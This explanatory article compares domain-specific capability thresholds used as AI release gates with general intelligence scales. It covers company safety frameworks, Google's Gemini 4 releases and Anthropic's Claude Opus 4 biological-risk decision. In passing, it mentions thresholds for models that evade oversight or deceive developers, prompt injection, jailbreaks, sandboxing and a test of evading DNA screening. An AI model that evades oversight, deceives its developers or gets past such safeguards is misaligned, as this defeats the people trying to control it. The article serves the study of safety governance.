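# Domain-specific capability evaluations as release gates, compared with general intelligence levels

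## What a release gate is

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies grade their models in two ways. A general intelligence level describes a model's overall ability, usually by comparing it with people across many kinds of task. One example is the Levels of AGI scale, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as people across most intellectual work, although definitions differ. A domain threshold marks the point at which a model could seriously help someone do one kind of harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers.

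The two grades can diverge because a model does not improve at everything at once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave this as a reason for tracking each domain separately. The company's obligations took effect when any one category of risk rose, even if the others did not. The framework also gave two practical reasons: specialists can write better tests for their own field, and a safeguard aimed at one domain disrupts less of a model's ordinary use.

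A release gate is a rule that makes a model's release, or the terms of its release, depend on the result of an evaluation. An evaluation is a test, trial or expert assessment of what the model can do. Gates apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Because the frontier moves as models improve, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability rather than by a fixed amount of computing.

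### From the harm to the decision

A release gate has seven parts: the harm feared, the path to that harm, the threshold, the evaluations, the finding, the safeguards required and the decision. To see how they fit together, suppose a developer has trained a frontier model named Larch and plans to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

The developer starts from a harm, here a biological attack that kills many people. Safety policies usually place this under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

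The path comes next. The policies call it a threat model, and it describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, and where they would fail without help. Larch's developer pictures a small group whose members have studied some biology at university but have never handled a dangerous pathogen. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) uses the same reasoning. Non-experts lack the knowledge to carry out many biological threats, so a model that supplies it removes the obstacle.

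The developer derives the threshold from the path. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities that a model must have to cause the harm. For Larch, the developer writes: "The model gives people with basic training in biology significantly more help in making a known biological weapon than textbooks and search engines do." The extra help that a model gives beyond ordinary resources is called its uplift. Without the comparison to those resources, the threshold would cover any model that could repeat information from a library book. Thresholds for cybersecurity differ in content, and several refer to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

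The word "significantly" leaves a lot to judgement, and so do real thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them.

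Larch then goes through its evaluations. The cheapest is a set of written questions, with experts' answers for comparison. In red-teaming, which costs more, people with relevant skills try to get harmful help out of the model or find other weaknesses in it. The developer also runs an uplift trial, in which two groups of volunteers work on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, one with Larch and the other with only the internet. In all of these, the testers have to bring out the most that the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses to answer may still have the ability, and an attacker may later find a way around the refusal. The second version of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, therefore calls for tests on a variant that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best tools available. Even then, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower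 bound on what the model can do.

Suppose that the volunteers with Larch complete 11 of 20 stages and the others complete 6. The developer must judge whether that difference is significant. It might find that Larch has reached the threshold, that Larch has not, or that it cannot rule the threshold out. In the third case, it might make a precautionary designation, which means treating Larch as if it had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework handled the same uncertainty with a margin. Its "early warning evaluations" were meant to give a warning before a model reached the threshold, since a model could otherwise cross it between two rounds of testing. The company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training).

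Larch's developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, so the gate requires safeguards. The developer trains Larch to refuse dangerous requests and adds a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks those that appear to involve weapons work. It also tightens security around the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues describe this part of a gate as an if-then pair, in which a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching value if a measure of risk reaches a set value. They say development or deployment should pause if the safeguards cannot reach that value.

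Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an orderly way to do this, borrowed from fields such as nuclear power. The developer writes a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker receives the argument and the review. The simplest argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. Larch's developer can no longer argue this, so it must show that the safeguards work. The decision-maker varies between companies. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final choice and may accept whatever risk remains. When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and the safeguards.

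### The possible outcomes

In Larch's case, the red-teamers get past the classifier within two days. The developer postpones the launch by a month, retrains the classifier, repeats the attack and then releases the model. The gate has led to a delay and added safeguards, and the public may notice little apart from some refused questions about viruses.

A developer can also restrict access. Microsoft's policy, for example, allows a first release to defined groups of trusted users. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had narrower options for a model whose safeguards were not ready. Anthropic could block some responses or have a less capable model answer in the dangerous domain. If such measures failed, it would withdraw the model.

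The most severe outcome is a halt to development. A halt may be warranted even before release because thieves could steal the model's weights, and METR adds that developers may be able to detect and correct some risks, such as a model that deceives them, only during training. Under Meta's policy, the company does not release a model at the "high" level, and it stops development at the "critical" level if it cannot reduce the risk.

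OpenAI's first framework had a similar rule. The company scored each model before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the post-safeguard score was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. A model with a dangerous ability could therefore still be released if safeguards lowered its score enough, which explains why gates seldom block a release outright.

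The terms of access matter because they change how many people can misuse an ability. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this in a formula. They estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Subtracting the figure without AI from the figure with AI gives the harm that the model adds. They then multiply by an exposure factor, s, for the terms of release. Public access through the developer's own servers has an s of 1 and vetted access has less. Openly published weights can have more, since anyone may copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

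In an invented example, criminals without the model attempt 100 cyberattacks a year and 1% succeed. With the model, they attempt 150 and 2% succeed. The model therefore adds two successful attacks a year under public access, or 0.2 if vetting reduces s to 0.1. Anterola and colleagues offer their own values for cyber risk only as illustrations, and they found too little evidence to support any number for biology.

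### How the policies spread

The idea of writing such rules down in advance came from METR, which in 2023 was still part of the Alignment Research Center and called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy set up AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give no useful help beyond what a search engine gives. It also promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements.

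Anthropic compared its policy to the tests that cars and aircraft undergo before sale. That autumn, it pointed out one limit of the comparison by asking readers to imagine that each new model of car might spontaneously acquire a dangerous new power. Unlike a car maker, which knows roughly what to test for, an AI developer has to keep checking for abilities it did not plan.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded risk in four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy) from low to critical. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at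 which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable."

Most of the policies came after that promise. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Some important developers are missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek in July 2026, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

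METR's comparison of the twelve, from December 2025, identifies nine common elements.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
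| Accountability | 12 |
| Updates to the policy | 12 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft state conditions for halting both deployment and development. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere has neither. METR counted any condition, however weak. G42 says it must pause development if it cannot reach the required level of security, while NVIDIA was counted for a general reference to pausing "when necessary". The count is also becoming outdated, because it used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own.

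### The claim about constraint

Given these rules, domain gates seem to have constrained the deployment of AI models more than general intelligence levels have. This is partly true almost by definition, because most general scales have no rule attached and so cannot constrain deployment. The claim is more interesting for general measures that do carry consequences. Magic's policy commits the company to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has tests for dangerous capabilities ready, so performance on a standard test acts as a gate. A contract can also attach rights or payments to the arrival of AGI.

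A release that a developer delayed, narrowed or cancelled because of a domain finding would be evidence for the claim. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had set the threshold before the test, rather than writing it to explain a decision already made, and if the restriction had lost the developer customers. Models that reached a high general level and went on sale with no change in their terms would also support the claim.

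Several things would count against the claim that an evaluation works as a release gate. The developer might release a model on its original terms after the model reached the threshold. It might have restricted the model anyway, for lack of computing power, because of a government order or because the model behaved badly in tests, in which case the gate did not cause the restriction. It might also move the threshold as its models approach it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' policies and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, although a language model did the first round of coding and no second person checked it independently. One removal directly affects domain-specific gates, since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no cybersecurity category, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

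Discretion makes each case harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and that it is often unclear who holds a veto. When the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and makes the decision, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the gate changed the outcome or only recorded a decision the company would have made anyway.

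## Google DeepMind's general scale and its domain thresholds

Google DeepMind wrote both the Levels of AGI scale, which grades general capability, and the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for specific domains. It can apply both to its own Gemini models, which makes it possible to compare what each requires of the same model.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing their risks and measuring progress. They analysed earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

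1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. A system does not have to be conscious or think like a person.
2. Measure both generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and performance (how well it does them).
3. Count cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Physical work is not required.
4. Judge the system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
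5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if those are hard to score.
6. Mark stages along the path to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

Under the fourth principle, a model's level is the same whether or not a company releases it. Morris and colleagues reasoned that a definition requiring deployment would bring legal, social and safety obstacles into a technical measurement.

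The scale grades performance from 0 to 5 and has separate columns for narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and general ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks on command | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
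| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill. For example, an assessor would compare a model's English prose with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general level, a system must reach it on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays competently but made elementary mistakes on other tasks, so they stayed at level 1.

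A second scale describes autonomy, or how much of a task people hand over to the system.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | None from AI |
| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Loss of skills |
| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks | Too much trust in its answers |
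| 3, Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | People treating the AI as human |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads and a person gives guidance | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5, Agent | The AI works alone | Misalignment, in which it pursues aims its developers did not intend |

A more capable model can be given more autonomy, but people can still choose to give it less. A school might want no AI in an examination, however good the available models are. Morris and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the scales of ability and autonomy together when they assess risk, and to choose carefully how people will work with a capable model.

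Moving from Emerging to Competent on DeepMind's general scale does not trigger a safety test, a new safeguard or a meeting of executives. There is also no agreed way to establish that a model has moved, because Morris and colleagues discussed what a future benchmark would need but left others to build it. This makes the scale hard to apply. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adopts the scale, places language models somewhere between broad AI and AGI but says their exact stage is hard to pinpoint.

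Other general scales also don't specify what a developer should do at a given level or score. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The last describes AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a percentage instead. It defines AGI as a system as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and gives equal weight to ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. OpenAI's stages are based on the kind of work an AI can take over, whereas the scores for each ability show gaps, such as both models' zero for storing new long-term memories. General measures have consequences only where someone adds them, as Microsoft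 and OpenAI did with the AGI clause in their contract and as OpenAI proposed to do with limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Google DeepMind's newer general framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Assessors would give a system and a large sample of people the same private test tasks for each faculty, then work out what share of the people the system beats. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles. For example, a model might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning.

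The two Google DeepMind scales also compare models with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A model could write code better than most of that sample and still fall well below the median professional programmer, which is closer to the comparison Morris and colleagues had in mind. The same model could therefore rate much higher on the newer scale.

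Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical systems and say that good tests are still missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. For release decisions, they recommend testing the whole system on the work it will actually do, and they do not propose basing those decisions on the profile. They say developers must also study the system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, as well as what it can do.

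### The thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) contains the company's release rules. It covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D) together with misalignment. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but short of "severe".

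| Domain | Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CCL | "Provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| CBRN | TCL | Gives the same actors enough uplift for a material risk of significant harm | None stated |
| Cyber | CCL | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
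| Manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| ML R&D | Acceleration CCL | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| ML R&D | Automation CCL | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |
| Misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understands its circumstances and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None stated |

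The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, and describe how well a company protects its model weights. Google added level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The extra measures include background checks and a response team on duty at all hours.

The automation CCL comes closest to a general intelligence level, since it compares a model with skilled people across a whole job. Unlike "Expert AGI", it covers one kind of work at one employer and sets a cost limit, and Google could check it against its own staff. The CBRN and cyber thresholds are less clear. Google gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for "severe", and readers cannot tell from the framework when a biological attack counts as severe rather than significant. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a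 team member at the AI governance research group GovAI, makes this criticism of the CBRN levels and calls the definition of the stealth TCL "notably vague".

### From evaluation to approval

Google runs what it calls a critical capability assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. The main evidence comes from early-warning evaluations, which test the model on the specific attacks Google is concerned about.

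Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL as a safety margin. For example, if a CCL were the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help, Google might set the alert threshold where a model can complete most of the separate steps but fails to combine them. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable.

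When Google updates a model, it decides whether the new version needs another full assessment. It considers performance on general benchmarks, among other things, because a large jump suggests that dangerous abilities may have grown too. General ability therefore plays a small part in the gate, since it can lead to a domain evaluation. Under the first version of the framework, Google aimed to test at fixed intervals. Under version 3.1, it tests when it judges that a change is large enough to matter.

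The framework does not restrict the release of a model that reaches no threshold. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for misuse, Google adds safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google reviews these safety cases before external launches. For the advanced ML R&D CCLs, Google has extended the reviews to large-scale internal use, where a model that speeds up AI research could do harm without being released.

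Final approval comes from "the appropriate governance function", but Google does not name the committee or executive responsible. The approver must find the remaining risk acceptable. Under the framework, that judgment can take into account how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and what other companies already offer.

Google judges whether a model has reached a misuse threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release the model, however, it may compare it with rival models already on the market. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. A model could therefore be well over the threshold and still pass the gate because a rival had already released a similar one. This reasoning is sound for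 a single release, but if every developer used it, each could cite the others' models to justify its own release.

Google may also skip the critical capability assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, provided that the governance function accepts the risk. This exception is relevant to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google first released to such a group.

### What the framework decided for Gemini models

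Before Argon, the framework led to warnings and extra precautions but did not block the release of any major Gemini model. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) recorded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift without reaching the CCL. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported an early warning for CBRN uplift, and Google released that model with additional safeguards. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also crossed the cyber alert threshold, again without reaching a CCL.

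Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google may well have followed its framework, but its customers had no way to check at the time.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a large step up in dangerous capabilities compared with earlier Gemini models. According to its main conclusion, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the stealth and situational awareness TCL.

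That wording combines two cautious phrases that imply different duties. "Approaching" a CCL would normally mean crossing the alert threshold, which calls for a response plan. Developers use "cannot rule out" for a precautionary designation, and only a model that Google treats as having reached a CCL needs a safety case. Mowshowitz found the report's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing on this point.

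In the ML R&D domain, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Argon had automated parts of the work, but people remained involved. This is far below the automation CCL, which a model reaches when it could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities.

### Why Argon began with restricted access

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu announced the model on 30 September as a system for coding, office work and cyber defence that would roll out soon. The first users were selected organisations in Google's Fairwind programme. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026), Fairwind vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it.

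Google had several reasons for starting this way. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the restriction to the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities and the danger of their misuse. The article also quotes Google as saying that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access before release, and that it wanted feedback from early testers while it improved the guardrails. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* (2026) lists four areas in which Google planned to strengthen safeguards first:

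- misuse by the model's users
- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads
- monitoring for misalignment
- the sandboxes, or closed environments, in which the model runs

The quoted statements give cyber ability as a reason for the restriction but do not mention a CCL. Two of the four areas, monitoring and sandboxes, concern what the model might do on its own, and prompt injection would be a problem for any model that reads untrusted text. The restriction also let Google give trusted defenders a version "without cyber guardrails" so they could use its full abilities to find and repair software flaws. A public release would have needed those guardrails, so Google had a reason to start with defenders even if the model had not been near any threshold.

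The timing also makes it hard to attribute the delay to the CCL. General access began on 13 October, the date on Argon's model card. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented Google's approach to the model's safety, came out the same day, and the safety report came out the same month. The public therefore learned that Argon might be approaching two CCLs at about the time Google lifted the main restriction. Google probably knew of the result earlier and may have acted on it, but its public statements do not establish that the CCL caused the delay.

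The restriction did change the terms of release. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google improved its protections against misuse during the preview. The public version refuses to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and has three layers of defence against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its refusals). It followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of Google's prompt-injection tests. Google gave access to subscribers to two paid plans and to developers, and widened the Fairwind programme at the same time.

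Google repeated the pattern with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected cyber defenders on 28 October. Google said Carbon was better than Argon at cybersecurity, scoring 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

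Both models spent 13 days in restricted access. If a finding about each model had determined the delay, the two periods could easily have differed, since Carbon was more capable and Google had already built many of the safeguards for Argon. The matching periods fit better with a standard staged launch, although two cases are too few to settle it. Still, starting with vetted defenders is a response to cyber ability, and Google adopted this kind of launch only once its models had become very good at finding software flaws.

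### One model under both grades

Suppose an assessor wants to grade Argon under each system. The Levels of AGI grade is hard to determine. Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, and 68.9% on the Vals Index, which covers finance, coding, law and tax. These scores measure how much of each test Argon got right, but not what percentage of skilled programmers or lawyers it would beat. To assign a level, the assessor would need people's results on the same tasks, and results from many other kinds of task. Suppose the assessor collects these and settles on level 2, Competent AGI.

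For the framework's purposes, the assessor interprets Google's finding cautiously and treats Argon as having reached the three thresholds that Google could not rule out.

| Grade for Argon | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| Competent AGI | Nothing |
| Cyber CCL | Add safeguards and test them, write a safety case, obtain approval before external release, and protect the weights at level 2+ or judge the existing security adequate |
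| CBRN CCL | The same for biological misuse |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Assess the risk of misalignment periodically, including in high-risk uses inside Google, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |

Google's duties depend on domain findings rather than on its general levels. If the assessor changed the first grade to Expert AGI, those duties would stay the same. But if new tests showed that Argon was clearly below the cyber CCL and its alert threshold, Google could release it without a cyber safety case.

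The duties in the table are weaker than they appear. Google can meet the security requirement by deciding that its current protection is good enough, for example because it matches what other companies use for similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google only "aims" to tell the authorities. The firmest rule is that nobody outside the company gets the model until the governance function, which Google controls, has accepted the risk.

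### The criticism that Google judges itself

The GovAI review welcomes the TCLs and the stricter security level, but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". It does not specify who makes which decision, who can block a launch or what happens if safety and product staff disagree. The review also notes that Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not say when that would be. Anthropic, by comparison, has promised external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

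Mowshowitz also worries that Google, like its competitors, increasingly runs many tests and then makes an overall assessment instead of tying the outcome to a particular score. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the three leading developers' decisions reasonable so far, but notes that none of them will commit to anything firm.

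Google partly concedes this, stating in the framework that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. There is a good argument for leaving room for judgement. A fixed score can become meaningless when models learn to solve the test without gaining the dangerous ability, and a company bound by that score would impose restrictions for no benefit. However, outsiders have few ways to check how Google exercises its judgement.

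The company has responded mainly by publishing more. Argon's safety report is 217 pages long, compared with 14 for its model card. Google says it expanded its reporting because fast-advancing capabilities call for more transparency and public accountability. The report includes independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks, and new assessments of loss of control. Critics have far more to examine than they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Mowshowitz complains that he often could not tell what the scores meant. Outside testers can also find dangers that Google's staff missed, but the framework gives them no say in the launch decision.

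Google has not disclosed that much for every release. When it finally published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson told Fortune that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family". On 23 November 2026, almost two weeks after Carbon's general release, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon. The once-per-family policy may explain why, since the two models belong to the same family.

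## Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released two models under different safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) measures that had covered all of the company's earlier models. Claude Opus 4, the more capable of the two, became the first released under the stricter ASL-3 measures, because it might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed these measures, though it had not established that it did.

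Anthropic's policy attached a definite duty to this phrase. Google used the same phrase about Gemini 4 Argon a year later without making clear what consequences it had.

### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect eight days before Claude Opus 4 launched. Under the policy, a model reaches the biological threshold, CBRN-3, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic measured this help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. It has since moved to thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

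Under version 2.2, a model could stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic showed that it was far enough below the threshold. That required four things:

1. an account of the most likely and most damaging ways in which someone could misuse the model
2. tests giving strong evidence that the model lacks the skills involved
3. proof that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of a version without safety training
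4. a forecast of whether further training or better prompting would change the results before the next round of tests

If Anthropic could not show all this, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. In a footnote to the policy, the company anticipates a long period in which it can neither show that models are close to the threshold nor rule out the risk.

The tests come in two kinds, rule-out and rule-in. A rule-out test sets a task that any dangerous model should manage, so a model that fails it is probably below the threshold. A model that passes may still be harmless, because the real task is harder than the test. A rule-in test is demanding enough that success is good evidence of danger, but it costs much more and usually needs human volunteers. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Opus 4 did too well to be judged below the threshold, but not well enough to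 show that it had crossed it.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, and a second internal team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision.

### The uplift trial

The test closest to the threshold was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

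| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had calculated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The published best estimate for Opus 4 was 2.53. Dividing 63 by 25 gives 2.52, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. The estimate was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out ASL-3.

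The uncertainty supports that judgement. The control group's margin of 13 points is more than half of its score of 25, so the number at the bottom of the fraction could easily be much smaller or larger. A standard approximation combines the relative errors of the two scores on a logarithmic scale:

ln(63/25) ± √((13/63)² + (13/25)²) = 0.92 ± 0.56

This is a ratio between 1.4 and 4.4 when converted back from logarithms. Anthropic did not define the "±", so it is unclear what the range represents.

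| If "±" is | Approximate 95% range for Opus 4's ratio |
|---|---|
| The spread between individuals, with nine in each group | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| A 95% margin on the group's average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| One standard error of the group's average | 0.8 to 7.5 |

All three ranges include 2.8, so under any of these interpretations the trial could not establish that Opus 4 was in the acceptable zone. Under the last one, it could neither rule out a fivefold effect nor show that the model had helped at all.

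This calculation favors Sonnet 4 less than its lower score suggests. Under the middle interpretation, its ratio lies between about 0.9 and 3.0, a range that also crosses the threshold. The Sonnet 4 group had also used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic therefore needed its other tests to clear Sonnet 4.

The trial could have cleared Opus 4, but perhaps no result could have reached either of Anthropic's thresholds for alarm. The upper cut-off was a fivefold ratio between the scores, and *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that five times 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the ratio could not have exceeded 4. The alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it means the difference between the scores, since the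 largest possible difference was 0.75.

### Red-teaming and automated tests

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models, with and without safeguards. Anthropic set no pass mark, but asked them whether releasing each model without ASL-3 measures would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the route to a weapon, and only modest improvement from Sonnet 4. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial had also run into at least one critical failure.

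The automated tests had numerical cut-offs.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model with tools | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the cut-off |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of them | 17 of 33 |
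| Evading the screening that DNA suppliers carry out | A complete success for at least one agent | No complete success |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
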